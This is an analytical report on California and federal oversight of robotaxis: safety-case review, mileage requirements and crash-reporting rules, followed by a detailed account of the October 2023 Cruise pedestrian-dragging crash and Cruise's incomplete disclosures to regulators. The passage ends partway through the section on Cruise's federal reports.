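A safety case tries to make this kind of judgment open to inspection. It starts with a claim about safety, gives an argument for why the claim would be true, and attaches evidence to each step of the argument. In practice a large claim breaks down into hundreds of smaller ones. A single hypothetical branch might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car does not delay fire engines that are responding to a call. |
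| Argument | The car can delay an engine only by failing to notice it, failing to get out of its way, or getting stuck. Each of these is rare enough. |
| Evidence | Recordings of 600 encounters with fire engines, none of which ended in a delay; track tests with blocked lanes; logs of how quickly staff freed stuck cars |

A reviewer can challenge each part separately. By the rule of three, 600 encounters without a delay put the rate of delays below 0.5%. If the fleet meets 50 fire engines a day, that could still mean one delay every four days, and the evidence can't determine whether this is acceptable. The recordings might also be unrepresentative. Cruise's paid driverless service at first ran only at night, and how a car behaves on an empty street at 3 a.m. may not predict how it behaves in rush hour. Finally, the claim might be too narrow, because it doesn't cover other ways a car can interfere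 with firefighters, such as driving over a hose.

The last problem is the hardest to spot, because a reviewer has to think of something that isn't in the document.

The usual criticism of safety cases is that the company writing one wants to reach a particular conclusion, so its engineers may look for supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. This happened with the British Nimrod, a military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a plane with a 30-year record must be safe, when the safety case was supposed to test that assumption.

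A safety case can still be useful when the company that wrote it has a stake in the outcome, because the company knows its system best and nobody else could write the first draft. But because of that stake, the safety case is only as good as the review it gets from people who would be happy to see it fail.

### California's criteria since April 2026

California now requires a safety case before driverless testing and again before deployment. The case has to cover five areas:

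- functional safety, meaning what happens when a part fails
- the safety of the intended function, meaning hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the car misreads a situation
- risks particular to machine learning
- cybersecurity
- operational safety

The evidence must show that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of crashes or injuries, a standard close to Waymo's own. The California DMV acknowledges in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that no single safety standard covers all of automated driving, so each company explains which standards and methods it used.

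The review could still be fairly thin. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Second Modified Regulatory Text* (2026) explains that companies submit a description of the safety case because the department considered the full evidence too technical and voluminous to request. The DMV may consult outside experts but doesn't have to, and the $3,275 it charges to process a deployment application would not buy much of their time. For driverless testing permits, it also dropped a proposal that companies report material changes to the safety case within 10 business days, after commenters said that "material" was unclear and the duty burdensome. Companies now send a description when they apply or when the DMV asks for one, so if their software changes often, the department may be relying on a description of an older version.

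The other main criterion is mileage, for which the 2018 rules set no minimum. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the new rules require a company to complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before it can begin driverless testing of ordinary cars, and another 50,000 miles before it can deploy them.

Under the regulation, miles count only if the car drives them in autonomous mode, on public roads, "throughout the intended operational design domain," and under a California testing permit. Simulated miles don't count, and neither do a robotaxi's miles in Phoenix or Austin. Only heavy trucks may count miles driven in other states, up to 400,000 of the 500,000 they need at each phase.

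The regulation requires a car that can operate with nobody in the driver's seat to cover 50,000 miles under a driverless testing permit before deployment. The Assembly paper describes these as miles with a safety driver, which would be an easier requirement.

The word "throughout" makes the rule weak because the mileage provision doesn't specify how many of the miles a company must drive on each type of road, or at what hours. A company could drive 49,000 miles on quiet streets and 1,000 on freeways, and argue that it had tested throughout its domain. A company that wants to change the operating conditions of an existing deployment permit needs only 25,000 more miles, with or without a safety driver.

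None of this changed the CPUC's separate requirements for robotaxi companies, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

### What 50,000 miles can show

At the human rate of about 4 police-reportable crashes per million miles, a driver would expect 0.2 crashes in 50,000 miles. If crashes are independent, the chance of having none is e raised to the power of minus the expected number, which gives the following results:

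| Crash rate compared with human drivers | Expected crashes in 50,000 miles | Chance of no crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.2 | 82% |
| 3 times as high | 0.6 | 55% |
| 10 times as high | 2 | 13.5% |
| 15 times as high | 3 | 5% |
| 30 times as high | 6 | 0.2% |

A car that crashes three times as often as a human driver would be more likely than not to finish the phase without a crash, and one that crashes ten times as often would have about a one in seven chance of doing so. The phase covers enough miles to detect only gross failure, meaning a crash rate about 15 or more times the human rate.

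The first 50,000 test miles are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because a safety driver is there to prevent crashes that would otherwise happen.

If the DMV adopted a stricter rule and refused a permit to any company that had a crash, it would turn away 18% of the cars that drive exactly as well as people. A car would need to drive 750,000 miles without a crash to show that it is no worse than a human driver, and a car that only matched human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without one. Any test that a good driver usually passes and a bad one usually fails has to allow some crashes and cover even more miles.

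Companies can also reach 50,000 miles easily. Ten cars averaging 25 miles per hour for eight hours a day would cover that distance in 25 days, and Waymo's present fleet drives it in a little over two hours. Cruise drove 790,000 miles in the six months that San Francisco studied, so it would have had little trouble reaching 50,000 before the August 2023 vote.

The mileage is more useful for assessing frequent events. If a car gets stuck and has to be retrieved once every 10,000 miles, 50,000 miles should produce about five such cases. Deployment applications must now include a summary of these immobilizations over the previous 12 months, along with crash reports and hard-braking events. San Francisco had asked for something similar in 2023. But the mileage rule sets no maximum for any of these events, so the DMV still has to decide how many are too many. For rare and serious failures, the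 DMV has to rely almost entirely on the safety case.

### Whether to start before safety is proven

The main argument for early deployment is that if driverless cars are safer than human drivers, delaying them leads to more injuries and deaths. Waymo estimates that its cars have avoided 841 injury crashes, most of which would presumably have happened if regulators had waited for proof that the cars were safer. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND report, Kalra and Groves modeled the effects of allowing self-driving cars in the United States once they were 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in most of the scenarios, and in some cases hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

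Nobody can tell in advance that a car is 10% safer, so a regulator has to act on a guess that could be too high or too low.

As a rough calculation, suppose a regulator is considering 10 million miles of driverless service, over which human drivers would have 40 crashes. If the cars are as safe as Waymo's, with 82% fewer crashes, they will have about 7, or 33 fewer than human drivers. If they crash three times as often as human drivers, they will have 120, or 80 more. Given only these two possibilities, approving the service reduces the expected number of crashes only if the regulator is at least 71% confident that the cars are as safe as Waymo's.

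If the regulator allowed only 1 million miles first, the bad cars would cause about 8 extra crashes instead of 80. Over that distance, the good cars would have 0.7 crashes on average and the bad ones 12, so the regulator could almost certainly tell which it had. This is a strong argument for the fixed increments that San Francisco asked for and the commission refused. The harm caused by delay is a reason to let a service begin, but not to remove the limit on its size at the same time.

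Small fleets, however, are slow to reveal rarer problems. Cruise had driven about 5 million driverless miles by the time one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The commission cited the need to learn from experience when it put off the city's request for an environmental review, writing that "we need the data this step will generate." That is reasonable if someone is collecting the right data, but the commission had just conceded that its reporting requirements might not be good enough.

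The main argument against early deployment is that it exposes pedestrians, cyclists and firefighters to an experiment they did not choose and whose profits go to the company. Passengers do choose to get into a driverless car, and the commission required Waymo to let them decline. On this argument, someone hurt by a car would still have a legitimate complaint even if the results for the city were good on average.

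Human drivers, including newly licensed 16-year-olds, also impose risks on people who never agreed to them. If driverless cars are safer, bystanders benefit without riding in them. But a fleet running the same software can make the same mistake on a hundred streets in one evening, which a single inexperienced driver can't do. Bystanders also have less reason to accept the risk when they can't find out how large it is. In August 2023, San Francisco was asking for that information, but much of it was either confidential or something nobody was required to collect.

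## What robotaxi companies must report after an incident

A robotaxi company holds the video and driving logs, so regulators learn about most incidents from the company. It must follow two sets of reporting rules. The federal Standing General Order covers crashes nationwide, and California has its own rules, which it rewrote in April 2026.

### Which crashes the federal order covers

NHTSA issued the order on June 29, 2021, and replaced it six weeks later with the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). It amended the order again in April 2023. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. The order also covers driver-assistance systems that need a human to watch the road, but the reporting duties are somewhat broader for driverless cars.

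A robotaxi company must report a crash on a public road if the crash meets one of the order's severity thresholds and the automated driving system was on at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it was over. The 30-second window means a company can't leave out a crash just because the system handed control to a person right before impact.

The definition of a crash is broad and includes any impact that causes damage, injury or death. A robotaxi can be involved in a crash without touching anything. If it brakes hard and two cars behind it collide, the company has to treat the collision as a crash involving its robotaxi. The reporting thresholds apply to everyone in the crash, so an airbag going off in someone else's car is enough to require a report.

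The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice," meaning information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that a company can avoid notice by not collecting crash data from its cars. It cited two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other from federal investigators after a month. NHTSA replied that its definition covers every source. That doesn't answer the objection, because the order doesn't require a company to look for crashes. This omission matters less for robotaxis, whose operators normally monitor their fleets closely.

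### The deadlines in 2023 and now

When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the second amended order was in force. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* describe how its deadlines differed from the present ones:

| Event | Order in force in 2023 | Order since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to the hospital, or a crash with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within one day, update within ten days | Report within five days |
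| An airbag deployment or a tow-away, with none of the above | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Any other crash | Report the following month | Report the following month, but only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, the robotaxi hit something, or no other vehicle was involved |
| New information about a serious crash | Update on anything material | Update the following month, for listed items only |
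| A month without crashes | Report that there were none | No report |

The report must include a narrative of what happened before, during and after the crash. What happened afterward is important because a car can do more harm after the first impact. A company that lacks some facts at the deadline must send what it has and explain what is missing. The filing by Cruise (2024) lists a one-day, a 10-day and a 30-day federal report on the October crash.

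A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Even at the full daily rate, the penalty for a single missing report would take more than 13 years to reach that maximum.

NHTSA gave several reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to meet it, even though the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Companies had also complained that one-day reports were more likely to contain mistakes. And in NHTSA's experience, most companies contact it directly after a particularly noteworthy crash, without waiting for the formal report.

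The first two reasons are good, but the third is weaker because a company that calls voluntarily also chooses what to mention. Requiring a written report within one day, under threat of a penalty, puts the company's first account on record before it has had much time to decide how to present the crash.

The $1,000 threshold could hide braking faults. NHTSA wanted to filter out minor cases in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi, since these rarely help its investigations. But a robotaxi that brakes for no good reason also gets hit from behind. The California State Assembly paper cites a study in which rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022. NHTSA investigated Cruise for inappropriate hard braking after several such collisions, and closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall. Investigators learn very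 little from one light collision but might detect a fault from fifty similar ones, most of which would now go unreported.

The change also makes trends harder to interpret. If a company's reported crashes fell after June 2025, the new threshold might explain some of the drop.

### What the federal order leaves out

A crash report doesn't show how often a car nearly hit someone. When NHTSA proposed to continue the order in 2026, it received fourteen comments, some of them asking for near misses, mileage or more detail about the crash scene. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published that May, NHTSA rejected all of these requests. It argued that near-miss reports would add to companies' workload. It also said that the order was meant to give early warning of defects, never to compare companies, and that it could ask for mileage during an investigation.

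Near misses are hard to define, and a company with more sensitive detection would report more of them, so the agency had some reason to be cautious. Its argument about mileage is less convincing. A robotaxi company already knows how far its cars drive, and reporting one number a month would take little time. NHTSA estimates that the entire program, including driver-assistance crashes, costs companies about $2.4 million a year in labor, or roughly $22,000 each. Without mileage, readers can't tell whether 20 crashes is a bad record or an excellent one, because that depends on how much the fleet drives.

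The order also doesn't require companies to report when a car gets in the way without causing a crash, such as by blocking an ambulance. NHTSA can still investigate these incidents. Six weeks after the notice, the head of NHTSA said that self-driving car companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

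### California's gap in 2023

California's old rule, *Reporting Collisions* in the California Code of Regulations, gave companies 10 days to report any collision that damaged property or hurt someone, using a DMV form that asked for a written account. The rule applied only to cars operating under a testing permit. Companies also had to send the DMV a yearly summary of their test miles and disengagements, the occasions when the software failed or the safety driver had to take over.

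Neither duty applied once a company moved its cars to a deployment permit, so the company had to report less to the state just as it began to carry more passengers over more miles. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025, more than half of them with passengers. All the companies testing in the state drove a combined total of about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

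The state's collision-reporting rule did not require companies to report deployed cars' crashes to the DMV. Companies kept sending those reports anyway, and the federal reporting order applied whatever state permit they held. The DMV learned about stalled cars only from social media and the news. San Francisco's transportation authority believed that the known cases were a fraction of the total, partly because many happened late at night, when few people were around to notice.

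### What California has required since April 2026

Companies must now send crash reports to the California DMV whichever permit they hold. The DMV's testing rules require the full federal report by the federal deadlines. If NHTSA rescinds its crash-reporting order, the June 2025 requirements will still apply in California. The DMV can also ask for video and sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, which companies must keep for three years.

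California's reporting rule became narrower in one respect when the state adopted the federal thresholds. The old rule covered any property damage, however slight, so companies may no longer have to report a light rear-end collision that they once had to report for a test car.

The rules also replace disengagement reports with four other measures. Reporting for at least three of them (system failures, immobilizations and miles) began 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect when the DMV finalized them on April 28, reporting began in late August 2026.

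Disengagements were a poor measure because a company could lower its count by intervening less. Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles with identical software. One tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and records 50 disengagements. The other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, and records 5. The second company appears ten times better, although its test is more dangerous. A company could also lower its count by testing on easy roads.

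System failures are a narrower measure, covering only cases where a safety driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. A company must report every such case, even if a simulation predicts that nothing bad would have happened. This gives the DMV a clearer list of technical faults, but the list leaves out malfunctions where no one takes over. A company might also argue that misreading a lane closure is a bad decision rather than a malfunction.

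An immobilization is a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the car or drives it, at the scene or remotely. In a monthly report, companies must give the time, place and length of each stop, and state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, a fire station or rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars got stuck within 50 meters of each other. San Francisco lacked nearly all of this information in 2023.

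The definition excludes a car that sits in a lane for ten minutes and then drives away by itself. After the December 2025 blackout, Waymo's cars eventually completed their trips, so many of their long stops that night might not have counted. The measure can also make a company look worse than it is. In 2023, activists disabled robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and those stops would have counted despite showing little about how the cars drive.

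Hard-braking reports are the closest thing in the rules to a count of near misses. A company must report an event if the car slows by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour) while braking harder than 5 meters per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second. The company must also report the type of object that triggered the braking, which could help the DMV find cars that brake unnecessarily. But hard braking is sometimes correct, such as when a child runs into the road, and a company that wanted a lower count could make its cars brake too gently. The requirement applies only to cars under testing permits on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, so it excludes most ordinary city streets and all deployed cars.

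Dividing these counts by monthly mileage gives rates. The testing rules require mileage totals for each car and permit, but no breakdown by road type or time of day. The DMV could calculate how often a company's test cars get stuck per mile overall, but not on freeways or near construction.

### Notices from the police

All of these figures come from the companies, but police officers can now add their own observations. Rodriguez (2026) reported in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that in September 2025, officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, watched a driverless car make an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket because there was no driver. An officer in that position can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance," which records the alleged violation, the time and place, and whether the car was driving itself.

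The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration documents, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV. The company has only 24 hours if the officer marks the notice for priority review because the car's driving seemed dangerous. The DMV can then ask for video and driving data.

The Assembly paper gives January 1, 2026, as the date this began, while the law firm Covington gives July 1. July is more likely because the DMV didn't finalize its rules until the end of April, and the dedicated emergency phone line created by the same 2024 law also has a July 1 start date.

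The state relies on companies to pass on to the DMV the notices police issue against them. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy, and the Assembly paper found no clear way for officers to check that a company had forwarded a notice. Sending a duplicate straight to the DMV would be a simple fix. Even complete figures would need careful reading, since the number of notices depends on where officers are and whether they do the paperwork.

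Koopman told Rodriguez that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a large company, and that what happens after a notice matters more. If the DMV looks for repeated violations and acts on them, the lack of a set fine may make little difference.

### Who can read the crash narratives

NHTSA publishes the federal reports every month, but a company can ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative. To withhold part of a narrative, the company must put brackets around that text and send a written justification. The agency can reject the claim. Tesla and other companies have withheld crash narratives from the public data.

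Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy. A detailed account can show competitors how a car's software makes decisions, and federal law prevents NHTSA from releasing genuine trade secrets. Engineers may also write more candidly if they don't expect their words to appear in the news or in court. NHTSA still receives the full text, so redactions don't stop it from investigating.

Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection, but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever" be confidential. This is the stronger position. Without the crash narrative, an outsider may know that a robotaxi and a cyclist collided but not which of them turned into the other's path. Without the software version, researchers can't check whether an update made the cars worse. And if a company withholds whether the car was within its operational design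 domain, the public can't tell whether it was driving in conditions it wasn't designed for. A company could describe what its car did without explaining the code behind it.

NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep all three exceptions, though it will continue to review what companies mark as confidential. It refuses to share the withheld text with state governments. California requires the full report directly from the company, so the DMV still gets the text, but this doesn't by itself make the narrative public.

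The federal order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which would give critics another chance to ask for changes. The agency also wants federal rules to replace what it calls an "onerous patchwork" of state requirements, so California could face pressure to cut back the additional reports it requires.

NHTSA also rejected proposals to have the reports independently verified, because checking them first would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh. Instead, it compares the companies' reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. This is a reasonable way to find unreported crashes, but it is less likely to catch a company that reports a crash and leaves out part of what happened. Police and journalists usually arrive after the car has stopped, and the company may have the only complete video.

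## The Cruise crash of October 2023 and what regulators were told

On the night of October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. Cruise had the whole crash on video, and more than 100 of its employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed government officials the next day. But nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging in that day's briefings to the company's three regulators, NHTSA, the DMV and the CPUC.

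Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise filed with the CPUC in January 2024. Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to write the main one. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, which wrote the other report, on the crash itself. Cruise redacted large parts of Exponent's report as confidential business information.

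### How the crash happened

At 9:29 p.m. the Cruise car, which had no passengers, was on Cyril Magnin Street, waiting at a red light to cross Market Street. A Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. When the light turned green, both cars set off, and a pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. During the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from 5.5 to about 13.5 miles per hour because its software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled.

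The rest took less than 12 seconds. Exponent timed each event from the moment the Cruise car hit her:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 miles per hour |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet in front of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends commands to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 miles per hour |
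| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| 5.8 | The mismatch in wheel speeds triggers a fault mode that makes the car stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest with a rear tire on her legs |

The car reached 7.7 miles per hour while the woman was underneath it. Cruise had programmed its cars to travel up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over, so she would probably have been dragged for much longer if the wheel had not slipped. The software treated the slip as a fault in the car and did not detect that a person was causing it.

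### Why the software pulled over

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact occurred. It classified the impact with the pedestrian as a side collision, which called for the milder response of moving to the edge of the road, out of traffic. If it had correctly identified a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

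Exponent found that the software made this mistake because it located an impact by where it had last tracked the object. Just before the collision, the pedestrian was so low and close to the car that its lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

A mislabeled lane edge in the car's map also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, which met the software's requirement for where to stop, but because of the map error the software rejected the spot and drove on to find another. If the software had had either the correct map or the correct impact location, the car would probably have stayed still.

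Exponent found no sign of a broken sensor or a software malfunction. California's 2026 safety-case rules treat hazards that arise without a malfunction separately from those caused by failed parts. Shortly before impact, the software had stopped recognizing the pedestrian as a person. Exponent concluded that this did not affect the decision to pull over, because the collision software treated anything other than a vehicle as a possible person.

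One of the car's side cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected them but never identified what they were. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have realized the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Remote assistance staff could have checked, but they connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, and by then it was already pulling over. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, argued that a car that may have hit a pedestrian should wait for remote confirmation before moving. He suggested that Cruise might have made its cars pull over immediately because of complaints that they blocked traffic. The unredacted text doesn't confirm this, but it is plausible, since San Francisco had complained for months about stopped cars. If so, an attempt to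 keep cars from blocking traffic made a rare emergency much worse.

### Whether the car could have avoided hitting her

In a statement released with the two reports, Cruise wrote that its car "unavoidably" struck the pedestrian. Exponent wrote only that the collision "may not have been avoidable." It calculated that the car would have stopped in time if it had reacted instantly and begun braking when she landed in its lane, but the software took about half a second to send a braking command.

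Even before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software was tracking both of them, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they would hit each other. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. If the Cruise car had begun braking within two seconds of the Nissan hitting her, it would have stopped short of her. Exponent suggested that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking calculation.

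A human driver would probably have done no better at this point. Exponent estimated that human drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and then at least 1.1 seconds to stop, slightly more than the total time available.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objected that Exponent kept changing its standard of comparison. Exponent accepted the car's confident prediction that the pedestrian would clear its lane, as people might expect of a precise machine, but excused its slow braking because a human would have been slower. Koopman also thought the car might have broken a California law that requires drivers to take care, including by slowing down, when they approach someone in a crosswalk. Slowing down while the pedestrian crossed its lane would have given the car more time to react to whatever happened next.

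This is a fair criticism of the car's driving, but it does not make Cruise responsible for the first collision. The police judged the Nissan's driver most at fault and also cited the pedestrian for crossing against the signal. Cruise was right that the initial news coverage was misleading, since it often left out the Nissan. Its efforts to correct that coverage shaped nearly everything it did over the next day.

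### What Cruise knew overnight

Cruise's incident team first classified the crash as a minor collision. Cruise took two hours to raise the classification to its most serious category and page up to 200 more employees. By then, a bystander had called 911 and firefighters had freed the pedestrian from under the car. Koopman found no indication that anyone working for Cruise had called emergency services.

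People at the scene had evidence of the dragging almost immediately. A Cruise contractor who took more than 100 photos and videos saw blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Cruise told the contractor to bring in the phone rather than post the images in the usual chat channel, apparently to protect the pedestrian's privacy. The images went into the company's incident database at 2:23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened that database later that day, but its records do not show who looked at the photos.

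According to notes from interviews that Cruise conducted more than a week later, one remote assistance worker in Arizona had seen the pedestrian thrown onto the hood and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two workers only after Cruise announced mass layoffs in December. One declined to be interviewed and the other didn't reply.

Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging on the night of the crash. Koopman pointed out that the word "employee" is easy to misread here, because the remote assistance workers were contractors. Those workers were best placed to know what had happened, but others were preparing to talk to regulators.

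Executives spent most of the night on the news coverage. The fire department had announced that rescuers found a woman pinned under a driverless car, but had not mentioned the Nissan. One Cruise vice president wrote that the company was "under siege." Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a line for reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. The team did not yet know that this was wrong.

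At 3:45 a.m., Cruise's director of systems integrity, an engineer who had been looking at data from the remote assistance center, posted a correction in the company's emergency chat channel, which had 77 employees in it at the time. According to the message, as transcribed in notes by the blogger Luu, the car had stopped beside the Nissan and then driven forward another one or two car lengths. The engineer replied "I believe so" when a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was underneath the car while it moved.

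More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. crisis meeting where the engineer's finding came up. Senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45 and considered correcting their public statement. They left the statement unchanged because, one participant recalled, they thought editing it would hurt their credibility. Staff kept giving reporters the false "complete stop" claim well into the afternoon, and several news outlets published it. When a Forbes reporter asked on October 5 whether the car had dragged the woman, Cruise decided not to answer.

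The engineers presented a full analysis to senior leaders at 12:40 p.m. and asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case." But a good record in ordinary driving was little evidence of how the cars would behave with a person underneath them.

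### Seven versions of the video

By then Cruise had several recordings of the crash, and which of them an outsider saw largely determined what that person knew:

| Length | When Cruise had it | What it showed | Who outside Cruise's own operation saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 9:29 p.m. | The impact with the Cruise car | Apparently nobody |
| 14 seconds | 9:32 p.m. | The Nissan hitting her, then the Cruise car's impact | San Francisco police |
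| 21 seconds | 10:04 p.m. | A slowed-down version of the 14-second video | Reporters, by screen share |
| 4 seconds | 1:06 a.m. | Only the Nissan hitting her | Apparently nobody |
| 12 seconds | 3:21 a.m. | The Nissan hitting her, ending before the Cruise car did | Probably nobody |
| 45 seconds | 6:28 a.m. | The whole crash, including the dragging | NHTSA and city agencies; the DMV disputes having seen all of it on October 3 |
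| About 9 minutes | October 13 | From a minute before the crash to the rescue, without the lower front camera views | The DMV |

The 45-second video was available from 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until four hours later, when it had processed all the car's other data.

Some of the explanation for the shorter video cuts is innocent, although they look bad for Cruise. At about 1 a.m., the head of government affairs wanted to show policymakers a clip that ended as the pedestrian landed in front of the car. Two colleagues argued for showing the longest video then available. None of them yet had the full 45-second video or knew about the dragging. Once it was available, the staff preparing for the federal and DMV briefings chose to show it.

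They also chose not to narrate the video. They would give a general account of the crash, play the video and answer any questions. Several of them described this as letting the video "speak for itself."

### The briefings on October 3

Cruise met first with the mayor's office. It played the full video twice for the mayor's transportation adviser over a poor connection, and nobody discussed the dragging. A Cruise vice president recalled that the adviser noticed the car moving again but did not ask about it. The vice president had not known about the second movement until seeing the video in that meeting.

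Before the NHTSA briefing, Cruise's deputy general counsel told colleagues that the car's second movement was the "biggest issue candidly" and that the company would need to explain it. The team prepared an answer in case someone asked why the car had moved, and decided to show the full video so that nobody could accuse Cruise of "hiding the ball."

The engineer then played the video from a home computer, over a connection that kept freezing or blanking the picture. At least two people recalled that on one attempt the engineer paused the video after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Everyone Quinn Emanuel interviewed from the Cruise side agreed that NHTSA had not seen the whole video clearly. Afterward, the team marked its prepared answer about the second movement "not discussed."

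NHTSA had already asked for the information that Cruise staff later argued it could have requested. In an email that morning, the agency asked about the car's movements "following impact" and whether the system or remote staff could tell that the pedestrian was trapped. During the briefing, a regulator asked whether the sensors could detect this, and the engineer said yes. That answer was misleading at best, because a camera had her legs in view but the software never recognized them.

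Someone in the meeting also said that the last thing one would want was for the car to move with a pedestrian underneath. Participants disagree about whether the engineer or a regulator said it first. The comment was probably about keeping the car still during the rescue, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had moved with her underneath. NHTSA received the full video at 1:40 p.m., almost three hours after the meeting, and learned of the dragging by watching it.

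The DMV briefing began at 11:30 a.m. and led to the most serious dispute. The DMV maintains that the video ended when the car first stopped. Most Cruise participants said that the engineer played the full version, though with more connection problems, and several believed that the DMV saw it in full at least once. One Cruise participant agreed with the DMV's account. The meeting agenda linked to the 12-second clip, and a forensic check established only that the engineer had the full video and had shared the screen for more than 20 minutes.

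Most likely, the engineer played the full video and the DMV did not see the end of it. The DMV described a video that ended when the Cruise car first stopped. The 12-second clip does not match that description because it ended before the car hit the pedestrian. A full video that froze or was interrupted does match, although the 14-second version might too. Ten days later, a DMV official complained that a new video lacked the nine camera views of the one shown before. This does not establish which version was shown, because Luu's notes list the 12- and 14-second versions as having nine views too.

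What anyone said about the file matters more than which file the engineer opened. Two participants recalled the engineer mentioning that the car went to a "minimal risk condition," but notes taken at the time do not include this. Even if the engineer said this, the phrase describes a safe stop, and no listener could have inferred from it that the car had dragged someone.

According to Luu's transcription, the deputy general counsel wrote to a colleague after the meeting that the bigger concern was that "no regulator has really clued in" to the second movement. Cruise did not contact the DMV to explain. When the DMV asked for video on October 10, the company offered to show it at a meeting instead of uploading it. On October 13, it presented the nine-minute version, which lacked the camera angles that showed the dragging best. The DMV insisted on the 45-second video and received it that day.

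A Cruise manager told the CPUC about the crash by phone, following approved talking points that left out the second movement. The manager claims to have offered to show the full video, but the CPUC analyst on the call said under oath that the manager did not. Internal messages partly support the manager. On October 10, before this dispute arose, a colleague wrote that Cruise had offered the video. The CPUC requested information two days after the call. Cruise responded on October 19, the last day allowed, with the video and a written account that mentioned the car pulling out of the lane but not the woman underneath it.

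Only San Francisco's transportation, police and fire officials fully discussed the dragging with Cruise on October 3, at a 3:30 p.m. meeting. This time the video played without trouble. A fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and the group replayed the video, as many as half a dozen times by some accounts. One official asked whether they were seeing the car move with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that they were.

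Two of the four Cruise employees there were watching the full video for the first time. One compared seeing the car move again to a "jolt of lightning." That reaction supports Cruise's claim that the video could reveal what had happened, but it also makes it harder to believe that the DMV saw the same footage clearly and had no questions. The agencies that learned the most that day had no power over Cruise's permits.

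### How a paralegal came to file the federal reports

Cruise also had to describe the crash in written reports to federal regulators. These were the only written accounts it had to provide without a specific request. It filed no narrative with the state, because California then required one only for cars operating under a testing permit.

Cruise had given the main responsibility for these reports to a paralegal, who had not been told about the dragging. At 11:30 a.m. on October 3, the paralegal sent a draft to a supervising lawyer, the deputy general counsel and the communications director. The draft said that the car hit the pedestrian but did not mention that it then dragged the pedestrian.

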